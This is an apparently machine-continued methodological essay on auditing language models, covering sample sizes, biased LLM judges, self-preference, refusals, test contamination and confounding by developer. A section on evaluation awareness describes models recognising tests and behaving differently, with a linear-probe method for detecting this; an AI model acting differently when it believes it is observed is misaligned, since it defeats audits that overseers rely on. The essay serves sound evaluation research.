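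For a long ranking, an interval for each model's place is often easier to use than 190 tests. The program redraws the prompts many times, using the same draw for every model, ranks the models each time and reports the middle 95% of each model's places. In the coding study, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first, with an interval from first to third, and took first place in 57% of the redraws. GPT-4.1 came ninth, with an interval from eighth to eleventh. Of the 16 models, only Claude Haiku 4.5 had an interval of a single place. Zhou and colleagues did not correct these intervals for the number of models, so they are, if anything, too narrow.

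Auditors don't have to program any of this themselves. *evalci* (2026) describes a standalone Python library for paired, clustered and corrected comparisons, and notes that every method in it is decades old.

### A plan for the running example

Suppose the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference between A and B on prompts like the ones in the test.

1. Write down the target and the comparisons. Here the target is the wider population of prompts, and A against B is the one planned comparison. The auditor will report the other pairs with a correction.

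2. Run a pilot of perhaps 50 prompts, three times each, on a few of the models. For each model, W is the average over prompts of R/(R − 1) × rate × (1 − rate), and B is the variance of the cell rates minus W/R. The pilot also gives the variance of the true differences between two models, D, which is the variance of the observed differences minus (W_A + W_B)/R. Suppose the results match the assumptions above, so that D is 0.077 and W_A + W_B is 0.066.

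3. Calculate the number of prompts for several numbers of repeats. Miller's formula for 80% power is

N = 7.85 × (D + (W_A + W_B) / R) / (difference)²

4. Add the costs. Suppose it costs $5 to write and check a prompt and one cent to run a trial. All 20 models share each prompt, so one more repeat of a prompt costs 20 cents.

| Repeats | Prompts needed | Trials per model | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
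| 1 | 310 | 310 | $1,610 |
| 3 | 215 | 645 | $1,200 |
| 5 | 196 | 980 | $1,180 |
| 25 | 173 | 4,325 | $1,730 |

Three and five repeats cost nearly the same, but five is a reasonable choice because it also gives a rough idea of the rate on each prompt. The auditor rounds up to 200 prompts, half about arithmetic and half about medicine, for a total of 20,000 trials, the same as in the original design. Detecting a 6-point difference between any two of the 20 models, with a correction for 190 pairs, would take about 500 prompts.

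5. Analyse the differences prompt by prompt, and report the results for arithmetic and medicine separately as well as together, since the auditor chose those two subjects deliberately and they are not a random sample of subjects. Publish the rate, B, W and both standard errors for each model, along with an interval for its rank.

If the auditor can't write more than 40 prompts, the best number of repeats depends on whether the claim is about similar prompts in general or only those 40. For the general claim, cutting the repeats from 25 to five saves 80% of the trials and raises the standard error of the difference only from 4.4 points to 4.7. For a claim about the 40 prompts alone, the same cut raises it from 0.8 points to 1.8, so the extra repeats may be worth running.

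## Whether scoring and test-taking are the same for every model

More prompts and trials reduce random error, but they can't remove an error that the judge makes more often on one model's answers than on another's. The models may also take the test differently. Some write five times as much as others, some often give no usable answer, and some may recognise that they are being tested.

### How a judge can create a difference

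Suppose models A and B both go along with a user's mistake in exactly 10% of trials. The judge catches 90% of these cases for both models. It also raises false alarms, wrongly flagging 2% of A's acceptable answers and 8% of B's, perhaps because B tends to restate the user's claim before correcting it. The rate that the auditor sees is

observed rate = true rate × hit rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

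Suppose models A and B both show a behaviour in 10% of their responses, and the scorer detects 90% of those cases for each model. If the scorer also wrongly flags 2% of A's other responses and 8% of B's, it flags 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 10.8% of A's responses and 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.08 = 16.2% of B's. The audit then shows a gap of 5.4 points between two models that show the behaviour equally often. When a behaviour is uncommon, a difference in false-alarm rates distorts the comparison much more than an equal difference in hit rates. If the hit rates had differed by 6 points instead, the false gap would have been 0.6 points.

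Judging errors distort comparisons less when they occur at the same rates for every model. They shrink the true gap between models, multiplying it by the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, but can't reverse it unless the judge is worse than chance. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety test covering several countries, flipped its judge's labels at random in 1,000 simulations, and the model rankings stayed close to the original (average correlations of 0.93 to 0.98). As the paper acknowledges, this doesn't rule out systematic bias.

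An auditor who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the formula:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

This gives 10% for both A and B. It is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language model judges, with a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in the error rates.

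People have to label some of each model's answers by hand to find those error rates. If the auditor did this for only one model and used its false-alarm rate of 5% for both, the corrected rates would be 6.8% and 13.2%, and the false gap would grow from 5.4 points to 6.4.

Much worse happens with real judges. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The estimates of its lead were:

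| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one shared labelled sample | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| PPI++, a labelled sample for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The first two methods put the wrong model ahead, with confidence intervals that exclude zero. PPI++ starts from the hand-labelled rate and uses the judge's other verdicts only to adjust it, giving them less weight when the judge is poor. It put the right model ahead but made the lead about three times too large. Both judges were barely better than chance at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so their verdicts contained little information for any formula to use.

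Judges' error rates also vary a lot with the strength of the model being judged. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared test results with three judges' verdicts on 35 coding agents' attempts to fix 250 software problems. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, accepted 2% of one agent's failed attempts and 69% of another's. All three judges accepted failed attempts more often from agents that solved more problems, even when Li compared agents on the same problems, presumably because a strong agent's failures are more convincing.

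The judges still ranked the 35 agents in roughly the right order, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.79, so their errors matter most for close comparisons. Across 20 pairs of related versions, reusing the older version's error rates for the newer one raised the average error in the measured difference from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

Some apparent judge errors are disagreements about what to measure. In a customer-service test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's completion rate on retail tasks was 9 points higher than GPT-4o's, according to the test's own check of the final records. GPT-6 Sol, acting as judge, put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points because it penalised a procedural habit of Claude's that the check does not cover. A shop that cares about procedure might prefer the judge's verdict.

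### What hand labels cost

Suppose the auditor labels 200 of each model's 1,000 answers by hand and relies on the judge for the other 800. With the error rates in the example above, and treating all answers as independent, the 95% margin on the difference between A and B would be:

| Method | Margin |
| --- | --- |
| Rogan–Gladen, a labelled sample for each model | ±6.6 points |
| The 200 hand labels alone | ±5.9 points |
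| PPI++ | ±4.3 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction removes the bias, but here it is less precise than ignoring the judge. PPI++ gains some precision from the judge's verdicts. Either method needs 4,000 hand labels for 20 models. This gain can be much smaller than in this example. Li found that, with 80 labelled problems, PPI++ narrowed the interval for a difference between two coding agents by only about 5%.

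Human labels contain errors too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that calibrating a judge against human labels measures its agreement with the labellers, and that the labellers' errors carry over into the corrected rate. In a set of web-browsing tasks that Li reanalysed, two experts agreed on 89.3% of the attempts they both labelled. At a minimum, labellers should not know which model wrote an answer or what the judge decided.

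### Judges that favour their own relatives

One possible cause of unequal errors is *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. It is hard to measure, because a judge that ranks its own answer first may be right.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 medical questions, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question. To hold the answer fixed, the paper compares the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that same answer. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

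The judges in this test favoured their own answers without seeing which model wrote each one, so hiding the names doesn't solve the problem. Showing the names on 200 of the questions slightly reduced the effect, from 1.24 places to 1.15. A judge can produce this pattern without recognising its own writing. If each model writes what it rates as a good answer, and models' standards differ, each will tend to rate its own work higher than the consensus does. The study also doesn't establish whether the judge or the consensus is right, and its check by physicians is unfinished.

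Many earlier findings of self-preference have weakened under closer examination. Studies often measured how frequently a judge voted for its own answer when that answer was the worse one. But a judge that answered a question wrong may also fail to identify the right answer, and might have voted for any model's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (January 2026) by replacing the judge's own inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. Only the votes that the judge's own answer received beyond those for the replacement count as self-preference.

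On MMLU questions, Gemma 2 27B gave its own wrong answers 43.2% of the vote on average, only 0.9 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the figures were 62.0% and 19.3 points. Across all the experiments, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant after adjusting for it. Most of the models are old, and more of the self-preference tended to remain in the larger ones, so current judges may still favor their own answers.

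Later studies disagree about how much self-preference remains. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that apparent self-preference disappeared after adjusting for quality and excluding two judges that hardly distinguished good work from bad. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found self-preference even where a program could check every criterion. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly mark it as passing when GPT-5 had written the code as when an unrelated model had. Errors were rare overall, though, as GPT-5 judged 97% of all the tests correctly. The ratio also doesn't match failures problem by problem, so some of it may be the uncertainty that Roytburg and colleagues describe. Pombal and colleagues do report that the preference remains after controlling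 for difficulty.

On HealthBench, a medical test with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 scored its own answers too high, while Llama 4 Maverick scored its own too low.

Judges can also favor answers from related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four older open-weight families compare answers written by other models. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from the judge of the same family than from the other judges. A simpler calculation, comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the rest, gave 16.0 points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi. That gap mostly reflected the quality of the two families' answers. Comparing different judges' support for the same family's answers gave 7.6 points for both.

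An auditor doesn't have to settle this debate. Self-preference affects a comparison by changing the judge's hit and false-alarm rates, and the auditor can estimate those rates from a hand-labelled sample of every model's outputs, whatever causes them. An audit of 20 models from all the major developers can rarely use a judge that is unrelated to all of them.

A panel of judges from different families helps, but Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five reduced the bias without removing it. Judges also share mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) tested 32 judges on three sets of language questions, and on 50 items all 32 disagreed with the human label. If their errors had been independent, even one such item would have been unlikely. Some of those items may be hard or ambiguous, but either way 32 matching verdicts provide much less evidence than 32 independent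 ones would.

### Longer answers

An answer's length can affect both the judge's verdict and the chance that a behaviour appears in it. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after adjusting for the question, the judge and the model that wrote it. Part of this advantage may be justified, since completeness was one of the criteria.

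A blog study, *Reading the Grain*, shows how length can distort a simple count. Four Claude Opus models wrote a total of 1,200 diary entries with no assigned task, and a program recorded which of 15 topics each entry touched. Opus 4.6 came first on 13 topics. But its entries averaged 2,000 words, against 360 for Opus 4.5, and one matching sentence was enough for an entry to count. Opus 4.6 kept its lead on eight topics under a mild control for length and on five under a strict one. Opus 4.8 took the lead on beauty, which had been one of Opus 4.6's clearest.

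Differences in entry length alone can produce leads like these. If every 100 words had a 5% chance of mentioning a topic, 17% of 360-word entries and 64% of 2,000-word entries would mention it.

Whether to adjust for length depends on the claim. The unadjusted rate describes what someone who reads the whole answer will encounter, but a claim that one model is more preoccupied with a topic needs a rate per 100 words. In the running example, a long reply has more room for a correction, which may come several paragraphs after the model has done the task as if the mistake were true. The scoring rule has to specify whether such a late correction counts.

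Asking every model for 200 words would make the answers more comparable, but it would also create a new condition, and some models might leave out the correction to save space. Comparing only answers of similar length would remove part of the difference the auditor wanted to measure if correcting a mistake makes answers longer. It is safer to publish the rates with and without this adjustment, along with each model's typical answer length.

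### Refusals and unusable answers

In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026), an audit of AI shopping assistants, models chose between two similar products, one of which carried a sales message such as "Only a few left in stock." They had to reply with "Left" or "Right". Any reply the program couldn't read counted as a non-response, which would have included a reply that named the product instead of its side. Amazon's Nova Pro had a non-response rate of 21%, and Buecheler and colleagues dropped it.

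Dropping models that often fail to give a usable answer is defensible when the aim is to estimate how much a sales message is worth, because nobody knows what the missing choices would have been. But a developer choosing a shopping assistant would want to know that one candidate failed a fifth of the time. Dropping such models also limits the comparison to models that suit the answer format.

Missing answers leave a model's rate uncertain, but the possible range is easy to calculate. Suppose model A gives no usable answer in 21% of trials and goes along with the mistake in 18% of the rest. Its rate over all trials is 14.2% if none of the missing answers would have shown the behaviour, and 35.2% if all of them would have. If model B always answers and has a rate of 12%, A's rate is higher either way. But if B fails to answer in 5% of trials and goes along with the mistake in 12% of the rest,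 its range is 11.4% to 16.4%. This overlaps A's range, so either model could have the higher rate.

These bounds suit answers that the audit lost, such as those cut off by a token limit. The auditor should first try to recover these answers by rerunning the trials. A refusal is different because the user receives it. A model that refuses to help has not gone along with the mistake, but if refusals count as successes, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. The clearest report gives each model's shares of answers that went along with the mistake, answers that didn't, refusals and unusable replies.

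A model can also answer every time without giving useful information. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first product in about 97% of trials, regardless of the sales messages. Because Buecheler and colleagues put the promoted product first in exactly half the trials, this habit leads the model to choose the promoted product at a rate near 50%, which looks like indifference to the messages. They left the model out of their claims about differences between models.

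### Recognising a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, whether or not its output mentions this. If models behave differently when they recognise a test, and some recognise it more often than others, then identical prompts don't test them under the same conditions.

Suppose two models both go along with mistakes 20% of the time in ordinary use and 5% of the time when they recognise a test. Model A recognises 10% of the audit's prompts and model B 70%. A's measured rate is 0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 20% = 18.5%, and B's is 0.70 × 5% + 0.30 × 20% = 9.5%. B looks about twice as reliable, although the two behave the same in ordinary use.

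*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models distinguish tests from ordinary use more clearly. It used a *linear probe*, a simple way to look for information in a model's activations (the numbers that each layer computes while processing text):

1. Run two kinds of prompts through the model, some that suggest a test and some that suggest ordinary use.
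2. At each layer, subtract the average activations for ordinary use from the average for tests. The result is a direction that separates the two kinds.
3. Run a second set of 400 labelled prompts, and score each by how far its activations lie along that direction.
4. Calculate how often a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A result of 50% means that the probe has found nothing.

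The researchers measured how far each model's best layer was from 50%. That distance grew with model size, from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, and they describe the trend as a power law.

The evidence for a general law is weaker than the title suggests. The main analysis names only ten models, from four families. The researchers left out Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend, and attribute this to the models' earlier exposure to benchmarks. Larger models usually have more layers, so picking the best layer gives them more chances of a high score. The result for one model, GPT-OSS 20B, also changed substantially with the chat template.

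Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. The two kinds of prompts may also differ in format. For example, the tests may include more multiple-choice questions, and a probe could detect that difference even if the model had no concept of being tested. The study couldn't examine closed models, because the probe needs access to activations, so extending the trend to the leading models of late 2026 is a guess. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that all the models in an audit recognise tests equally often.

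The natural remedy is to use prompts that look like ordinary requests, ideally real requests that people have made. Ansari and colleagues used 620 medical questions that practising American physicians had put to a medical search service. The people who compiled the questions checked them for identifying details.

Real requests give the auditor less control. Few contain exactly the kind of mistake under study, and many can't be used for privacy reasons. One compromise is to insert the mistake into real requests, which keeps the typing errors and gaps in context that invented prompts tend not to have. The auditor can then mix the edited requests with untouched ones and ask each model, in separate trials, which are tests. If one model identifies the edited requests far more often than another, the comparison between those two is less trustworthy. Similar rates are only mildly reassuring, because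 a model may not report everything it can detect.

### Prompts that later models have already seen

Published prompts can end up in the training data of later models. Buecheler and colleagues put their prompts and the record of every trial on a public website, as good practice requires. A developer who later gathers text from the web may collect the prompts, the models' answers, and articles about which answers looked bad.

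A model trained on that text could learn the approved answers to those particular prompts. It could also learn that the prompts belong to a test, which would raise its evaluation awareness, perhaps only on this audit. In both cases the test is familiar only to the newer models, so a difference in results can look like progress from one generation to the next. Repeating the audit won't reveal the problem.

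Held-out prompts, which the auditor keeps private, can reveal it. The auditor writes both sets together, assigns prompts to them at random, and publishes only one. Suppose the results look like this:

| | Public prompts | Private prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model released before publication | 20% | 20% |
| Model released a year later | 8% | 17% |

Judging by the older model's scores, the two sets are about equally hard. The newer model improved by 12 points on the public prompts but only 3 on the private ones, so the other 9 points probably come from familiarity with the public prompts. Measuring a 9-point difference reliably requires about as many private prompts as public ones, which doubles the work of writing and checking them.

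Testing a closed model also sends the private prompts to its developer, who may keep them. An auditor can ask for terms that forbid the developer from keeping them, or replace some of the prompts each round.

The greater drawback is that outsiders can't repeat the private part of the audit or find its faulty prompts. Even careful work contains such faults, as Kelly and colleagues found when they audited their elementary questions. Publishing a few sample prompts and the instructions for writing the rest allows a partial check, and an independent group could inspect the full set in confidence.

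The auditor can also publish a cryptographic hash of the private prompts, a short code calculated from the text that would change if anyone altered a word. The hash has to be public from the start so that, when the auditor releases the prompts a year or two later, readers can confirm that they are the originals. Li recorded file hashes for the coding-agent study in a private repository and acknowledges that this gives weaker assurance than a public, independently dated record.

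Once the prompts are public, the auditor needs new ones, and scores on the new set aren't directly comparable with scores on the old. The auditor can link the two sets by running some of the same models on both, but only if developers haven't withdrawn those models by then.

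## What a difference between models can be attributed to

An auditor can measure a gap between two models accurately and still not know why it exists. In the running example, model A goes along with users' mistakes in 18% of trials and model B in 12%. A might be smaller than B and a year older, with different training data, different post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) and a hidden system prompt. Any of these differences, or several together, could cause the gap.

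In an experiment, a researcher would assign properties such as model size and training data at random, so that everything else balanced out on average. Nobody does that with commercial models. Developers change many properties at once, so the possible causes of a difference vary together. Statisticians call such causes *confounded*, and extra prompts or trials don't separate them. Statistical adjustment can help when the auditor knows the relevant properties and they don't vary together too closely. But an audit of 20 models has only 20 combinations of properties to compare, and developers of closed models often don't publish their training data or even the model's size.

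### Twenty models from five developers

Related models, like related plant populations, are not independent cases. Suppose 20 models come from five developers, four models each. Three developers are American and two are Chinese, and every Chinese model shows some behaviour more often than every American one. Putting the label "Chinese" on eight of the 20 models at random would give that result one time in 125,970. But a developer's models tend to share data, methods and sometimes weights, and country varies only between developers, so the random labels should go on developers instead. There are ten ways to choose two developers out of five, so this would give the same result one time in ten. Adding more models from the same five developers can't reduce that chance.

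With real results, a "country effect" can depend on one or two models. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of identical AI agents played a game in which each agent decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. With no manager and no communication, the cooperation rates were:

| Model | Developer's country | Cooperation rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | US | 100% |
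| GPT-4o | US | 99.7% |
| Gemini | US | 96% |
| Grok | US | 16% |
| DeepSeek | China | 64% |
| Qwen | China | 0% |

The American models average 78% and the Chinese ones 32%, a gap of 46 points. Of the 15 ways to label two of the six models "Chinese", two put the labelled pair at least 46 points below the rest and three put it at least 46 points above, so assigning the labels at random would produce a gap this large a third of the time. The gap shrinks to 14 points without Qwen and grows to 67 without Grok. Adding ten more versions of Qwen would make the Chinese average look much more reliable but would add almost no information about Chinese developers in general.

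### How closely models are related

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using over 350 models in total. The first data set had 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second data set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

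Even unrelated models would often choose the same wrong answers, because some are more plausible than others, so differences between pairs of models are more informative than a comparison with random picking. In the second data set, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 points more agreement on errors, and sharing a base architecture with 7.6 points more. On the HELM questions, sharing a developer was associated with only 2.2 points more agreement, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more than two models of average accuracy.

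Counting developers instead of models is an improvement, but it doesn't guarantee that the cases are independent. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them.

In *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (August 2026), Qiao, Ding and Fan gave 10,000 prompts to 32 newer models from six families. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaged the distance between two models' answers over all the prompts. For 21 of the 32 models, the closest other model came from the same family, compared with about five expected by chance. The number was 14 with a method that ignores which answer belongs to which prompt and compares only how each model's answers are arranged relative to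 one another.

Qiao and colleagues found that the distance between model families shrank with release date. If that trend continues, two new models from rival companies may be less independent than two old ones were. But the prompts came from 13 benchmarks, most of which have right answers, so models would also become more alike by getting more questions right. GPT-2, from 2019, is by far the oldest model and the farthest from the rest, so it may account for some of the trend. The researchers collected one answer per prompt and don't claim to know what caused the convergence.

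### Recovering a family tree from answers

When developers don't disclose a model's ancestry, an auditor can try to infer it. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a method from population genetics. An unfinished piece of text stands in for a gene, and the first four characters that a model adds stand in for a variant of that gene. The program collects 32 continuations of each of 128 texts from every model, then calculates the similarity of two models as

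S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(ΣP₁² × ΣP₂²)

where P₁ and P₂ are the shares of each model's continuations that begin with given characters, and the sums run over all texts and continuations. S is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the models have no continuation in common. The distance between the models is −log S.

Suppose model A continues the text "I like" with "choc" 80% of the time and "ice " 20% of the time, while model B does so 60% and 40% of the time. Their similarity is 0.94 and their distance is 0.06. If model C always writes "ice ", its distance from A is 1.42. A standard algorithm then builds a tree from all the distances. Yax and colleagues applied this method to 111 open and 45 closed models. For five models from the Mistral family whose history is public, the inferred tree had the same branches as the real one.

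*LLM DNA* (2025) compares whole answers instead of their first few characters. It converts each model's answers to 600 prompts into one short list of numbers. Across 305 models from 153 organisations, it found previously undocumented relationships. Its tree of the models also put generations such as Llama 2 and Llama 3 in roughly the right order without using release dates.

Similar answers don't prove descent, because two developers may have used the same data or trained on the same third model's outputs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that PhyloLM and another output-based measure ranked pairs of models differently, so the choice of method matters too. An auditor should also infer ancestry from prompts unrelated to the behaviour under study. Otherwise, the auditor could classify models as relatives because they behave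 alike, then use that classification to explain why they behave alike.

A model can also be descended from another company's model. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the political restrictions in DeepSeek's R1 model carry over to models distilled from it. An auditor who sorted models by developer could therefore put a model distilled from R1 in the wrong group.

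### Whether the developer predicts cooperation

Affonso concluded from the 25-model game study that a model's developer is the dominant predictor of how cooperative it is, explaining more variance than size, reasoning or generation. The table cited for this lists each developer's average and range but no analysis of variance. According to the supplementary notes, formal tests would have too little power with so few models per developer.

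The published rates allow a rough check of whether the developer matters. The table below shows how much of the variance between models' cooperation rates lies between developers. Some of it would even if the developer didn't matter. If the models were sorted at random into groups of the same sizes, the average share between groups would be (number of developers − 1) / (number of models − 1).

| Models | Share of variance between developers | Average for random groups |
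| --- | --- | --- |
| All 25 | 40% | 25% |
| The 16 mostly cheaper models | 26% | 40% |
| The other 9 | 69% | 25% |

Among the 16 models that met the same range of opponents, grouping by developer explains less of the variance in cooperation rates than a random grouping typically would. The high share it explains among the other nine comes largely from four Claude models, which cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time. Splitting the 25 models into these two groups explains 36% of the variance, against 4% for a random split. The two groups also differed in price and in the opponents they faced, so the difference between them can't be attributed to a single cause.

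Anthropic also accounts for the clustering in the models' written reasoning. The average distance between developers was 1.33 times the distance within them, but the ratio fell to 1.0 without Anthropic. So the evidence supports only the narrower claim that four closely related Claude models cooperated at similar and unusually high rates. Affonso suggests the cause may be constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models on written principles, but acknowledges that observational data can't identify the mechanism. Anthropic's two Haiku entries cooperated only 39% to 40% of the time, though against a different mix of opponents.

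The evidence for a change between OpenAI's generations is better. Affonso reports a fall in cooperation from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but those models differ in both generation and size. Among models with the same size label, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 38.5% to 6.3% across three successive Mini models, and from 15.1% to 1.5% across two Nano models. All five were in the larger group. The size label therefore can't be the whole explanation, but OpenAI may have changed the data, the architecture and the post-training each time.

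### Whether Chinese models' answers reflect regulation

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), Pan and Xu tested whether models from China censor political answers more than models from elsewhere. Chinese regulation would be a more specific mechanism for such a difference. Rules that China adopted in 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content such as incitement to subvert the state. Companies must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many services to the public.

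The study used 145 questions about Chinese politics from three sources: events that censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Nine models answered the questions, generally in 100 separate conversations with the order shuffled each time. Four models were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five were American (three GPT models from OpenAI and two versions of Meta's Llama 2).

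| Model | Refusals to questions in Chinese |
| --- | --- |
| BaiChuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
| The five American models | 0% to 2.8% |

The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals. The groups differed less clearly in accuracy. About 8% to 22% of the Chinese models' answers were completely wrong, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

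Every Chinese model refused more often than every American one, but the nine models come from only six developers, four Chinese and two American. If the country labels were assigned to those developers at random, this perfect separation would occur one time in 15. The comparison between countries is therefore weaker than it would seem from the thousands of answers, and the argument depends on how well Pan and Xu can rule out other explanations.

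One possible explanation for the difference between the two groups of models is that Chinese models learned from Chinese text, which reflects a different culture and decades of censorship. Pan and Xu reasoned that, if so, refusals should be much more common in Chinese than in English. All the models did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between the two groups. This test is suggestive at best, because gaps in the training text could also affect answers in English.

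Chinese developers might also have had less computing power or served customers with different tastes. These explanations predict a similar gap on every topic, so Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 questions on less sensitive subjects. The gap was much smaller on those questions, which is good evidence against a general difference in ability or willingness to answer. It is weaker evidence against censored training data, because censorship removes text on sensitive subjects in particular. Refusal counts don't settle whether censored training data caused the gap either. The program that detected refusals looked for phrases including "I do not know", so it could count a model that lacked the information as refusing.

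Another clue is that ChatGLM, which had the fewest refusals of the Chinese models, was the only Chinese model tested in a version from before the rules took effect on August 15, 2023. But that is a single model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also explain the difference. They say their study is observational and doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals.

Regulation seems very likely to contribute to the gap, and some of the evidence for this comes from outside the audit. Pan and Xu quote the Chinese regulator's account of a 2025 campaign in which companies strengthened their filters for sensitive content. The audit can't show how much of the gap comes from filters, post-training or censored data. Regulation may work through all three, because the rules also cover training data.

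Later studies changed the request while keeping the model the same. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) gave ten models requests that differed only in whether the activity took place in China, a foreign country or a fictional one. Chinese models refused far more often when the activity was in China. They also refused more often when a request could mobilise people, even if the activity was peaceful and supported the government. A general shortage of ability or training data would not easily produce that pattern. The gap also appeared in open-weight models, so filters on a company's own service can't fully explain it. The experiments can't show which stage of development produced it.

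The same kind of contrast can help separate two explanations for a low rate. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measured how readily 19 models help with information operations, which are organised attempts to influence opinion. Chinese models complied less than most Western ones, which might reflect either safety training or censorship. The benchmark therefore compared benign political claims with claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. Compliance was less than 10 points lower for the critical claims in ten models, and Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the critical claims (83%) than with the benign ones (70%). The paper attributes part of the apparent safety of two Chinese labs' models to censorship.

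### Designs that isolate a cause

To find out which part of a model's development causes a behaviour, the auditor needs models that differ in as few ways as possible.

| Comparison | What it can isolate | What it leaves unexplained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model, two versions of a request | The effect of the changed wording | Why the model responds to it |
| A base model and its post-trained version | The effect of post-training as a whole | Which part of post-training matters |
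| Successive checkpoints (saved copies) from one training run | When the behaviour appears | Which of the changes since the last checkpoint produced it |
| Two models that differ in one training step | The effect of that step on this model | Whether it has the same effect on others |
| Two sizes from one generation | The effect of size, if data and training match | Any differences in how the developer made them |
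| Two generations from one family | The total change between releases | Which change mattered |

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied political sensitivity by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base model to reproduce its post-trained version's activations on harmless prompts. The match carried over to other subjects, but not to topics that are sensitive in China. The same procedure with Llama 2 left no such mismatch, so the result isn't just a side effect of the method. This suggests that Qwen's post-training introduced the sensitivity, although the comparison can't show whether the restriction was deliberate or accidental. The same topics stood out in a DeepSeek base model, so pretraining (the earlier training on large amounts of text) may contribute in some models.

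A developer or researcher who can train models can go further and swap training data between them. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) did this for cognitive biases, such as irrational choices between gambles, by fine-tuning different pretrained models on each other's instruction data. Models given the same instruction data should end up alike if the biases come from that data, whereas each model should keep its own pattern if they come from pretraining. The study traces the biases mainly to pretraining, with fine-tuning modifying them.

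Suppose a researcher did the same with models A and B, and measured how often each combination goes along with a user's mistake:

| | A's instruction data | B's instruction data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's pretrained model | 18% | 16% |
| B's pretrained model | 14% | 12% |

The finished models are in the top left and bottom right corners, and an ordinary audit would measure only the 6-point gap between them. The other two cells show that 4 points come from the pretrained model and 2 from the instruction data. With real models, the two contributions might not simply add, because the same data can affect two pretrained models differently. The researcher should also train each combination several times with different random seeds, since models trained the same way can still behave somewhat differently. Few outside auditors can run these experiments on the leading closed models.

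Comparisons within a family are more practical. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 older models, with a large model, a smaller one and a predecessor from each of the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. Each model answered each of 16 questions from psychology 100 times. Six questions concern preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten concern beliefs, such as estimates of probability.

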